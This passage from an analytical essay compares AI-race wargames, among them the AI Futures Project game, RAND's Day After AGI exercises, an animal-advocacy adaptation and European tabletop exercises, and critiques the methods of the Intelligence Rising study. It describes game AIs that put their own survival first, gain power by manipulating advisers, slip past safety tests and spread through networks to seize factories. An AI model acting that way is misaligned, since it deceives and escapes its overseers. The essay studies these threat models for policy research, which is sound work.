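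Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that the US-China relationship would allow. He thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

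Some Chinese commentators wanted the next round to be more concrete. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the state-media account 玉渊谭天 argued that the two sides should define what counts as a major risk and agree which incidents they must report. It also wanted them to agree how quickly to report, what information to include and what would happen if a side didn't report. Such rules would give the channel something like treaty terms, including a way to tell whether a party was breaking them. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

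UDN reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next dialogue, and Caixin still described it as upcoming on 24 November. There is no confirmation that it took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

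## What exercises by other teams found

Most of the evidence so far about racing and treaties comes from one game, Intelligence Rising, in which three facilitators made nearly all the rulings. Other teams have run exercises set in a similar period with different rules. If those exercises produce the same patterns, the patterns are less likely to come from Intelligence Rising's rules or its facilitators' opinions.

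### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project's exercise takes about four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. According to the project's *About Us* page, the team has developed and run more than 30 iterations. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

Each round lasts half an hour and represents a few months, so a whole game may cover little more than the two years in a single turn of Intelligence Rising. Players have to make decisions that the longer turn would skip, such as whether to let the public use a new model.

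The game starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy. The designers start here because they think it is the last point in their scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. They doubt that major governments will intervene much earlier, or that any company's security will be good enough to keep China out.

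These choices fix in advance two things that are decided during play in Intelligence Rising. This game always starts after the theft has succeeded, so it can't show how likely the theft is. It also always starts after governments have delayed acting, whoever plays them.

In Intelligence Rising, advanced AI is a technology, and players roll dice at the end to determine whether it is safe. In this exercise, a person plays the AI from the start, with goals drawn at random. These may be the goals its makers intended, other goals, or a mixture. The other players therefore face an opponent who can react to their precautions, and they may still have time to notice that something is wrong.

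In June 2025 the AI researcher Steven Adler wrote in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, that such a game had changed how he thought about AI risk. About a dozen people took part. Two played the US president and the chief of staff, and one represented the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The resulting character wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if forced to choose.

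The AI became more capable each round, including at training still more powerful AIs. Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would make better plans than his. This could make the games too optimistic about the humans' chances. But the facilitator also decides whether a plan works, and a facilitator who expects a superintelligence to succeed may rule that a mediocre plan works.

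The AI Futures Project reports that most games end with somebody developing superintelligence. In some games, governments hardly react and the leading company ends up with the power. Whether the AI follows human intentions also varies. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan happens in some, and a few have escalated to a world war. The project gives no counts for any of these outcomes.

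The project also drew on more than a dozen of its exercises, with hundreds of players, when it wrote *AI 2027*, and the exercise now starts from that scenario. A new game that ends much as the scenario did is only weak evidence for it, because the exercises and the scenario helped shape each other.

### Who asks for the pause

In two of the project's games, the organisers gave one government an unusual character. In the first, the US administration was much more competent and much more worried about AI than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause worked and the humans won easily.

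In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one. It considered both a catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other human players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts would. China could not get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

A participant in both games attributed the difference to what each state could expect if negotiations failed. The United States had more computing power and international influence, so without a deal it would probably win the race, at some risk of losing control to the AI. When it proposed a pause anyway, China was glad to accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. When China was the one asking, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't care about the risk. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to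 oppose the United States.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning the race and China has a 10 per cent chance. A race has an 80 per cent chance of ending safely, and a joint pause would raise this to 95 per cent. Each state cares only about its own share of the future, which would be zero after a disaster.

Without a deal, the United States can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the future and China 8 per cent. With a deal, the United States needs a share of at least 76 per cent (0.72/0.95) to be as well off, and China needs just over 8 per cent. A worried American president can therefore offer China anything between about 8 and 24 per cent and leave both states better off.

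If the president thinks AI is safe with or without a pause, racing seems to be worth 90 per cent of the future, so the United States won't accept a deal that gives it less. This leaves at most 10 per cent for China. A Chinese government that insists on 20 per cent, because it won't live under American dominance, could have made a deal with the worried president but not with this one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more boldly by pushing harder for a deal early, though he agreed its position was difficult. The game begins only about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves little time to build a coalition or close the gap in computing power. He wanted to try the scenario again to see whether China could win.

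In the example, a bolder China might try to make an American victory less certain. If its chance fell to 60 per cent, even the unworried president would accept a 60 per cent share, leaving plenty to negotiate over. But the ways of reducing that chance include sabotage and threats of force, which in Intelligence Rising often led to the conflicts that players wanted to avoid. It is unclear whether boldness would have saved the humans in this game or started a war.

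Each result also comes from a single game. Even if the humans had a 50% chance of winning under both set-ups, they would win the first game and the AI would win the second a quarter of the time. The games differed in the AI's goals too, because the exercise draws them afresh each time. In the game with the cautious China, the AI sought power strongly, within some ethical limits. An AI that sought power less strongly might have left the humans better off even without a treaty.

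The AI gained influence mostly by persuading people, well before it was superhuman in general. Important people on every side relied on AI advisers, and the AIs used conflicts between humans to advance their own goals. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. The participant wasn't sure real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises.

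Kokotajlo estimated that one company's data centres ran about 20 per cent of all AIs in the game at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups controlled roughly 90 per cent of the world's computing power and money. Members of the public had access to the best models for part of the game, but this didn't change the ending much.

At one point missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan more valuable. If the world's stock of chips equals two years of Taiwanese production, one month's output adds about 4 per cent to it. After strikes that destroy three quarters of the stock, a month's output adds about 17 per cent. So an attack meant to slow everyone down can give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan's chip factories.

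### Actors without computing power

Animal advocates have adapted the AI Futures exercise to their own concerns. They first ran it unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote a new scenario and revised it after a trial. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played the revised version in Warsaw, in four rounds over three hours. The organisers assigned roles by expertise, and the roles covered governments, AI laboratories, meat companies, producers of alternative proteins, advocacy groups, funders and the media.

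The game's scenario began in January 2029, with China introducing an AI system for raising caged chickens, both at home and in parts of Africa. American labs announced AGI after the second round. Animal advocates ran large campaigns against the Chinese system in several African regions, but consumers cared more about cheap and plentiful meat. Public pressure, their usual method, needed more time than the game allowed.

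Advocates inside the AI industry did better for a while. Vegan employees of a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and the strike briefly worked. Once AGI arrived, the company no longer needed them, and the US government ordered it to dismiss them. Other sympathetic employees had become very rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. US authorities then revoked or froze the charitable status of some groups and foundations.

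The advocates got furthest where a government already wanted something similar for its own reasons. As war became more likely, several states invested in alternative proteins to secure their food supply. But in the first round, the United States had banned cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells) by executive order, which stopped its domestic industry from developing.

A pause in AI development did not last long. By the final turn China was stockpiling food for a war with the United States, and the earlier run of the animal scenario had also ended in escalation between the two countries. One participant thought the animal organisations had been badly underprepared, so better strategies might have achieved more. The organisers didn't regard the story as a prediction. In a future version they would make players devote more of their actions to animals, because the AI race took up so much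 of the game.

The designers of Intelligence Rising had left out such roles because they rarely changed an ending. The Warsaw game also suggests that they rarely do, but it shows that the four-team format leaves out actors who can't change who wins and may still care a great deal what the winners do about chickens, jobs or charities. Some of these matters were decided in the first round.

In 2026 the designer D. Scott Phoenix tested a much larger game, *The Endgame*, in Berkeley. About 40 people played three rounds in roughly an hour and a half. Teams represented investors and the public as well as states, laboratories and the AI. An earlier version had a European Union team, whose players apparently found little to do. In the Berkeley test the United States and China went to war early. The three people playing the public complained for two rounds and then attempted something like a coup,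 which the game never resolved. No scores or budgets limited what a team could attempt, so the facilitator's judgement mattered even more than it does in Intelligence Rising.

### RAND's crisis meetings

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, ten to sixteen people act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. There are no rival teams. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the participants on events, and they discuss options from their staff and recommend a course of action. In a second turn, the crisis has usually worsened, and they make another recommendation.

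An exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months ahead and otherwise assume politics and security much like today's. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) write that AGI's potential effects are too large and uncertain for the government to handle mainly through laws passed in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises and want to find out what officials would wish they had prepared.

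RAND writes both turns beforehand, so the first round of advice doesn't change what happens in the second. This is closer to a decision game than to a tabletop exercise as Gruetzemacher and colleagues define them, though RAND calls it a tabletop exercise. It can show what people with government experience disagree about, but it can't show a race escalating because nobody plays China or an AI company.

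Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. This works out to 13 or 14 people per run. On its page *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The reports on three of the scenarios (Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift) cover a total of 20 runs.

#### Who attacked Los Angeles?

Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency report, published on 22 October 2025, covers four runs that began that spring. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the committee learns that AI agents acted on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories,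 and they don't communicate.

The 50 participants included both experienced decision-makers and people who study them. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the fourth run. The third run had one current or former official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

Participants in every run argued about who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

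Officials who almost agree about the evidence may therefore give opposite advice. Suppose that mobilising against an innocent China does 100 units of harm, and that failing to mobilise against a guilty one does 60. Mobilising is better only if the chance that China is guilty exceeds 62.5 per cent (100/160). An official who puts the chance at 70 per cent would recommend mobilising, while one who puts it at 55 per cent would recommend calling Beijing.

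Because participants did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards aggressive and disruptive measures. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications. Many wanted the government to be able to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly. None of these steps would have been enough by the second turn, when the AI agents had spread so far that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

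#### Working with companies and with China

Participants wanted to shut down dangerous machines but doubted that the government could. It would need to know where the machines were, and the companies that made, sold and ran them, some of them abroad, would have to cooperate. In two runs, participants discussed compulsory shutdown switches, which raised concerns about security and civil rights. Some thought the switch would have to be physically part of the machine, because a compromised system might ignore a command.

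The government also depended on companies to understand the attacker. Most people with the necessary skills work in the private sector, and the owners of affected networks would hold much of the evidence. Participants were unsure whether the government should build its own team of AI analysts or arrange in advance to borrow experts from the labs. Borrowing experts is quicker to set up, but it could leave the government relying on the company whose model had escaped.

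In the second turn of all four runs, participants considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before a crisis, so that the people at each end would know each other and understand the danger. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 serves a similar purpose. Participants also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos, but some of those measures, such as moving troops, could make Chinese officials less willing to use such a channel.

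In the two groups that discussed what to tell the public, some participants thought civilians should help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed. In every run, at least some participants argued that AI research had to continue during the attack, because defending against such attacks would probably require AI.

RAND planned to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities supplied, such as rapid attribution, to find out how much they help. That would be more informative than another list of what participants want.

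#### When participants disagree about the race itself

The Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, is closer to the race in Intelligence Rising. In it, US intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has launched a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

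Participants' responses depended on what they feared most. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to hold back its progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about the dangers of AI would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. People who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took drastic options more seriously, including some that could destabilise relations with China. They also wanted to act faster than normal government procedures allow.

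RAND's exercise is a helpful addition to Intelligence Rising, whose rules reward a decisive lead, because RAND's participants could question whether such a lead was possible. Their advice depended on what they concluded. They wanted the government to be able to check whether the advantage was real and whether the company had built what it claimed. A quick answer might keep a president from racing for something that didn't exist, or might show that the race was as serious as the company said.

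Many participants were willing to help the company in the meantime, and proposed investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or even classified data. American company teams in Intelligence Rising ask for similar help. In both exercises, the government would be offering this help before it could judge the company's claims by itself.

### Exercises in 2026

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, continued RAND's series in April 2026 and covers ten runs with 119 participants. In its scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create. A pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changed the biological threat or only strengthened it, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely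 to misuse them. Their highest priority was better surveillance for outbreaks. The exercise adds little about how AI companies behave because its race is for weapons rather than AGI.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three more relevant exercises, whose participants were all senior officials. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila ran them in Germany, the Netherlands and France, one in each country. Fifteen to twenty officials acted as the cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using an invented AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company behind it.

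Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise it and damaging an asset the government had paid for. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded from their games that nationalisation solves coordination problems best, but these exercises suggest that a government with a stake in a company may be slower to restrain it. The officials thought public money could be better used as leverage to make the developer share information.

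They needed the leverage because they could not reliably test the model themselves and had to trust the developer's assessment. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and asked for thresholds agreed in advance to settle this. The second turn introduced an equally capable competing model with few safeguards, which anyone could download and run, so a deal with the first company no longer solved the problem. Shamir and colleagues report that international negotiations were necessary but too slow to help during the crisis, much like the last-minute treaties in Intelligence Rising.

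*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews, earlier research and five RAND tabletop exercises to argue that businesses and civil society can sometimes make up for gaps in government action. The animal advocates' experience suggests some caution, because their influence depended on donors, employees and tax rules that a government could override within a turn.

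*AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a similar full-day exercise that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The participants came from government, academia and business.

### Which patterns recur

The table compares these exercises with Intelligence Rising. The last column is as important as the second, because a pattern the designers wrote into the opening would recur whatever the players did.

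| Pattern | Where it appeared | What the set-up contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks between rivals | Intelligence Rising; every AI Futures game | Intelligence Rising has a score for cyber power |
| China steals American AI research | Intelligence Rising; AI Futures games | In AI Futures games it happens before play starts |
| Escalation between the United States and China | Intelligence Rising; some AI Futures games; both runs of the animal scenario; *The Endgame* | Most of these games make the two countries the main rivals |
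| China invades Taiwan | Intelligence Rising; some AI Futures games | Both assume that AI depends on Taiwanese chips |
| A pause fails or nobody agrees to one | Intelligence Rising; the AI Futures game with a cautious China; the Warsaw game | Late starts leave little time to negotiate |
| Governments depend on companies for information or expertise | Intelligence Rising; Robot Insurgency; Two Moonshots; the European exercises | RAND's scenarios begin with a government that lacks information |
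| Actors without much computing power rarely change the ending | Early versions of Intelligence Rising; the Warsaw game | The stories centre on whoever builds the most advanced AI |
| A US-led pause gives humans an easy win | One AI Futures game | The US government was unusually worried and competent |
| AIs win largely through persuasion | One AI Futures game | The facilitator decides how persuasive an AI is |
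| AI company employees strike, then lose their leverage | The Warsaw game | The scenario brought AGI after the second round |
| A government hesitates to act against a company it funded | The European exercises | The scenario made the company a national champion |

The single-game results deserve the least weight, though the successful American pause has some support from Intelligence Rising, where early pauses also often prevented a catastrophe. Axios reported in March 2025 that the developers of Intelligence Rising had become more worried over time about governments using force to stop whoever is leading the race, and the escalation in other teams' games fits that worry.

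However, the teams have ties to each other. Eli Lifland and Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project helped with the animal advocates' version. Matt Chessen, who co-wrote two of RAND's reports, and Adler both commented on drafts of *AI 2027*. The European exercises use RAND's method. RAND and the designers of Intelligence Rising cite the same 1996 essay by Parson to explain what games are good for. Many of the players also come from a fairly small community of people at AI laboratories, think tanks and policy offices who read the same scenarios.

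Agreement between games is weaker evidence when the teams share ideas. Suppose a pattern has an even chance of being real, and a game shows it 80 per cent of the time if it is real and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't. One game that shows the pattern raises the chance to 67 per cent, and three independent games that show it raise the chance to 89 per cent. If the second and third games merely reproduce the first one's assumptions, the chance stays at 67 per cent. The real teams are somewhere between fully independent and merely repeating each other's assumptions.

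The evidence about escalation between the United States and China is weaker, because nearly every designer began with those two countries in a race. The finding that governments depend on companies has better support. It appeared among players competing to win and among officials who were only giving advice, in Europe as well as the United States, and in crises unrelated to who would build AGI first.

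## How the evidence was recorded and what the rules build in

Most of the detail about how these races unfold comes from Intelligence Rising, so it matters how its designers reached their findings. Three people who had helped design the game also ran it, listed what they remembered, and wrote the study with a fourth author. They had no recordings to analyse and no outside observers.

### From memory to findings

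The designers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after every game. It had space for the date, the place, the group, any changes to the format, and the main events of the game. Facilitators also ranked eleven themes by prominence, including treaties, military threats, spying and competition for researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Facilitators had written reports for clients on about a quarter of the games, so at least roughly 15 games had neither a form nor a report. The journal received the paper in September 2024, four years after the oldest games were played.

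Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, had not run any of the games, and he led the rest of the process:

1. He and the facilitators agreed on three questions. What do policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years? Which storylines and behaviours recurred? How had the facilitators' own views changed?
2. Saeri gave each facilitator a reminder of that person's own forms, leaving out everyone else's.
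3. Each facilitator wrote a list of answers alone.
4. In a joint session, they put the answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped the notes and named the groups.

They ended up with five insights for policymakers, twelve clusters of recurring events and eight clusters of changes in their own thinking.

Writing the lists separately was a sensible precaution because it kept the facilitators from simply agreeing with whoever spoke first. But they had been exchanging lessons for years to improve the game, and they acknowledge that their reflections weren't independent. In the preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the person who led the elicitation "an independent party", but that person is a co-author. The questions also covered insights and recurring patterns, but not games in which a pattern had failed to appear.

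According to the study's appendix, 33 of the 43 games had only one of the three facilitators, nine had two, and one, in May 2023, had all three. Most games therefore had no second facilitator who could correct a faulty memory. But the three mostly watched different games, so a pattern they had all noticed would have appeared in three largely separate sets of games. The published clusters don't show which facilitator noticed what.

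The study also doesn't report how many games each event happened in. It describes events as happening "often", in "quite a few" games or in "a large minority". The closest it comes to a frequency is that China invaded Taiwan in about a third of the "most recent" games, but it doesn't define how many those were. This vagueness matters most for rare events. If the "few games" with an agreement to slow down or build RTAI jointly were five, and the agreement broke down in four of them, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of breakdown would run from 28 to 99 per cent. Facilitators' rankings of the eleven themes could have yielded rough counts for 17 games, but the study doesn't report them.

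Gruetzemacher and colleagues give one wrong number, though none of their findings depend on it. They write that 38 games took place outside conferences, 22 paid and 17 unpaid, which adds up to 39. According to their appendix, one of the 22 paid games was at a conference, on 3 March 2023, so the correct number of paid games outside conferences is 21.

### The facilitator's rulings

A facilitator who remembers that an attack failed is also remembering their own decision that it failed. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes up the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin's argument that an adjudicator is a game's "dominant player". Whoever decides how moves turn out controls the situation that everyone else has to respond to.

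Wargamers call adjudication rigid when results follow fixed rules and free when they follow the adjudicator's judgement. In the semi-rigid form, the rules produce a result that the adjudicator may change. Intelligence Rising mixes all three. Research on the technology tree is fairly rigid, policy actions are closer to free, and the safety roll uses dice with odds that the facilitator partly sets.

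Epstein tested how much this choice matters, using 378 actions from nine games of an exercise in which AI systems act as referees. He kept every die roll the same and changed only how the referee set the number needed for success. Judging the same actions a second time changed 3 to 6 per cent of the results when an AI judge started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, and 14 to 16 per cent when the judge set the number freely. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but total successes changed by only 8 because most reversals cancelled out. One of the organisers' published findings rested on just 15 rulings, and it appeared more or less often in every repeat run.

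A five-turn game of Intelligence Rising has 40 policy actions (four teams, two actions each per turn). If a human facilitator were as inconsistent as the free AI judges, about six of those actions would turn out differently on another day. This estimate is rough because people may be more or less consistent than AI judges. Epstein's paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and he works for the project whose exercise he tested.

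Inconsistent rulings would make a common pattern, such as frequent theft, less clear but wouldn't hide it. A consistent bias is worse because playing more games doesn't reveal it. A facilitator who believes that war always destroys safety research will rule that way in every game, and after 20 games that belief will look like a finding.

Avin and colleagues recognized from the start that results in the free-form games depended heavily on what they called the facilitator's "world model". They let players object to rulings in the discussion after each game. The later study doesn't include a list of those objections, which would have shown the results players found hard to believe.

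### Who played

The players weren't representative of the people who would make such decisions. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe, one in Singapore and eight entirely online. Most of the groups were recruited by word of mouth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the players tended to be younger, more educated and more affluent people from Europe and North America.

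In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so, and 14 more had at least a couple of such people. All five conference games were held at events of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people who work on AI risk.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this expertise makes the players' actions more realistic. It probably does for research decisions, since these players know what a laboratory might try next. But people who know about AI don't necessarily know how a cabinet argues or what a company board will tolerate. Avin and colleagues had earlier noticed that many players had some idea of what a US president wants and can do, but not of what the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory does. The list of client groups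 in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study includes AI companies, insurers, universities and think tanks, but has no category for governments, although three groups are listed only as "other".

Players who have read about AI races may also act out what they have read. If a player expects the runner-up to attack, an attack will seem like the realistic move when she plays that role.

The players' bias affects how much weight each finding deserves. In almost every game somebody championed AI safety, but one would expect that from these players even if real governments and companies contained no such person. The same players never delayed deployment over safety concerns. That finding deserves more weight, because their background should have made them more likely to delay.

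### The portrayal of China

In the study's games, China often acted "relatively rationally and consistently" to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and was typically more responsible and predictable than the United States. Players on the Chinese team assigned researchers to safety work or had Tencent do so.

The rules account for much of the predictability, since only American players face elections and extra checks on nationalisation.

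No rule makes the Chinese team act responsibly, so that behavior comes from the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players were much more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones, though the researchers doubted that confident portrayals were more accurate. A player who cares about AI safety but knows little about Chinese politics may give the role her own priorities. She is also free to act on them, because she has no election to win and no company to persuade. She can use actions for safety that an American president would use to stay in office, so the same person might look more responsible as China's president than as the American one.

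These games can't show whether the Chinese government is really more careful than the American one. Other conclusions depend on their portrayal of it as more careful, which partly explains why the facilitators became more accepting of a Chinese victory and why nationalisation looked so successful.

Games with Chinese players would be the obvious check, but none of the 43 took place in China. The one in Singapore was for a student group, and the appendix gives no location for the eight online games. The study doesn't report nationalities, so some players may have been Chinese. No results from a comparable game with mainly Chinese players appear to be public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want such games run in other parts of the world and with other kinds of players.

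### What the rules decide in advance

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the game rules behind most of their recurring trends. Based on that list and the facilitators' usual rulings, the table below sorts the main findings by how much they depend on the rules, from most to least.

| Finding | What the rules and rulings contribute | What players could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances very quickly | The designers set a pace faster than their own estimates | Move researchers to safety or products |
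| Chance decides the ending | A safety roll follows deployment even under a good treaty | Improve the odds, but not avoid the roll |
| Governments fall behind and stability drops | New products keep causing harm, and a government has two actions | Regulate early or plan ahead |
| US policy is less consistent than China's | Only the United States holds elections | Keep the previous president's policy |
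| Nationalisation works best in China | American attempts face extra checks | Prepare for it earlier |
| Treaties break down | A treaty alone wins nothing, and the facilitator may secretly offer each party the chance to cheat | Comply |
| Rivals steal research | Teams have a cyber power score and secret actions | Spend more on defence, or hold back |
| The runner-up attacks | A rival's safe RTAI means defeat | Negotiate, or accept second place |
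| Governments rarely make audits a priority | An audit competes with more urgent actions | Ask for one |
| Chinese government and company act as one | The facilitator presents them as separate teams | Act separately |
| No team delays deployment over safety | Waiting doesn't win the game | Accept the facilitator's offer |

The first few rows are assumptions that the game illustrates. Avin and colleagues sped up AI progress partly to make the game more dramatic, and partly because decision-makers would need the practice if transformative AI arrived within decades. They said they pointed out this bias in every discussion after a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later found that real progress had been closer to the game's pace than they had expected. This supports the designers' guess, but they chose the pace themselves, so it would have been the same if real AI had stalled in 2021.

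They also write that everyone should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to a roll of the dice. That may be right about the real world, but in the game, dice decided the ending because the designers chose that rule.

Using giant companies as the teams is another assumption. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that start-ups have led much of the innovation in AI. They chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. Using giant companies could affect the finding that American companies bargain with their government as equals, because a start-up that needs new investors every year would have less bargaining power than a company with its own cash.

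Three of the study's five insights for policymakers are that AI poses risks to whole societies, that it can destabilise them well before RTAI, and that a few companies and states hold most of the power over it. These may well be true, but they rest mainly on published research and current events, and the 43 games add little support.

In the middle rows, players had a real choice and the rules gave them a reason to choose badly. If the rules instead counted a treaty that lasted to the end as a victory for everyone who had signed it, players would probably cheat less. The finding that treaties break down therefore depends heavily on the scoring. Theft seems to depend less on it, because a team that wanted only to avoid falling behind would still have a reason to steal.

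The last row is harder to judge. The rules discourage waiting, because a team can't win that way, but accepting the facilitator's offer would not have broken any rule. The teams' roles may also have affected their judgement. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who read the same material judged it differently depending on their assigned roles. A team that has played Alphabet for four hours may sincerely believe that its system is safer than it is.

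### What a count of zero proves

The study's only clear count is that no team delayed. Memory is less of a problem for this count than for the study's other findings, because a facilitator could easily forget whether theft happened in 20 games or 30 but would probably remember a team that had RTAI and refused to use it.

Delays could still have a small chance of occurring even though the study recorded none. If each game independently has a chance *p* of a delay, the chance of seeing none in *n* games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 5 per cent, 43 games would pass without a delay about 11 per cent of the time, so the study can't rule out that rate. If *p* were 20 per cent, the chance of 43 games without a delay would be less than one in 10,000.

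The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of zeros would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)⁴³ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 6.7 per cent.

A common shortcut, 3 divided by the number of games, gives 7 per cent. This assumes that all 43 games reached the choice and that they were independent of each other. But some ended earlier, for example when one bloc gained a decisive lead in cyber power. The games also shared three facilitators, one set of rules and overlapping groups of players. The next table shows how much these factors could change the figure. The 30 games and the correlations it uses are invented.

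| Assumption | Independent games it amounts to | Upper bound on the rate of delay |
|---|---|---|
| All 43 games count fully | 43 | 7% |
| Only 30 games reached the choice | 30 | 10% |
| Only the 17 games with forms count | 17 | 16% |
| Games with the same facilitator have a correlation of 0.1 | 18 | 15% |
| All games with the same facilitator end the same way | 3 | 63% |

The fourth row treats the games as three equal groups of about 14. The effective number of games is then 43 divided by 1 + (14.3 − 1) × 0.1, or roughly 18. The last row is an extreme case, and the truth is probably much closer to the rows above it. Sometimes several teams faced the choice in the same game, but this adds only a little evidence because rivals watching each other in the same room are hardly independent.

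So delay was rare in these games, with a rate perhaps below 15 per cent. These bounds apply to similar players under similar rules. The calculation gives no bound for a real company, which could lose its staff or customers and whose directors could go to prison.

### What such a study can deliver

Lawfare distinguishes three uses of wargames: teaching, exploration and analysis. The designers of Intelligence Rising built it for teaching and also use it for exploration. Claims about what "usually" happens are analysis, which needs better records than teaching or exploration.

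Elizabeth Bartels, who designs games for national security research, divides the games that inform policy into four kinds. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them,

- system exploration games draw out how experts think a problem works and how it might develop,
- alternative conditions games compare decisions made in different circumstances,
- innovation games look for options that break with current practice, and
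- evaluation games judge what players do against a standard.

The 43 games come closest to system exploration. They show how people who think about AI for a living expect governments and companies to behave, and what those people do when others interfere with their plans. When players with strong views on safety still deploy risky systems, for instance, their community can learn something about its own expectations.

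The project falls short as a study of alternative conditions. The games differed in their players, facilitators and starting events all at once, so nobody can tell which difference changed the ending. The project had modest results as an innovation game, since government teams struggled to invent policies. Its most original idea may be the promise of autonomy after RTAI. An evaluation would need a standard for good play, set before the games began.

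The study's results are therefore best treated as a list of hypotheses. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* explains that broad, open questions tend to generate areas for future analysis, while focused questions more often yield specific hypotheses. "What happens in a race to RTAI?" is a very broad question. Another War on the Rocks article, by a national security game designer, recommends combining games with modelling and exercises because each method produces a different kind of evidence.

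Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend their method on similar grounds. They call the work a reflection on their experience and describe its biases at length, including that the facilitators were few and similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They followed a structured process to limit those biases. At least 39 games included AI experts. They also argue that a game with few actors can be plausible because only a few companies and states steer AI. They invite other teams to develop their own games and compare the lessons.

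This defence works when the games are used to explore possibilities. A scenario can be worth preparing for even if nobody knows how likely it is, and a government that had never considered the theft of its leading company's model would learn something from a single game. The defence is weaker when the study claims that one course of action is best, as it does for nationalisation, because the games never tested the alternatives under similar conditions.

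Better records would help even with explaining events. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, holds that wargames can show how and why an outcome came about, but don't predict what will happen in a crisis. To explain an outcome, a researcher needs to know what the players were thinking at the time. Three years after a game, a facilitator can recall the attack much more easily than the argument that led to it.

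### A better study

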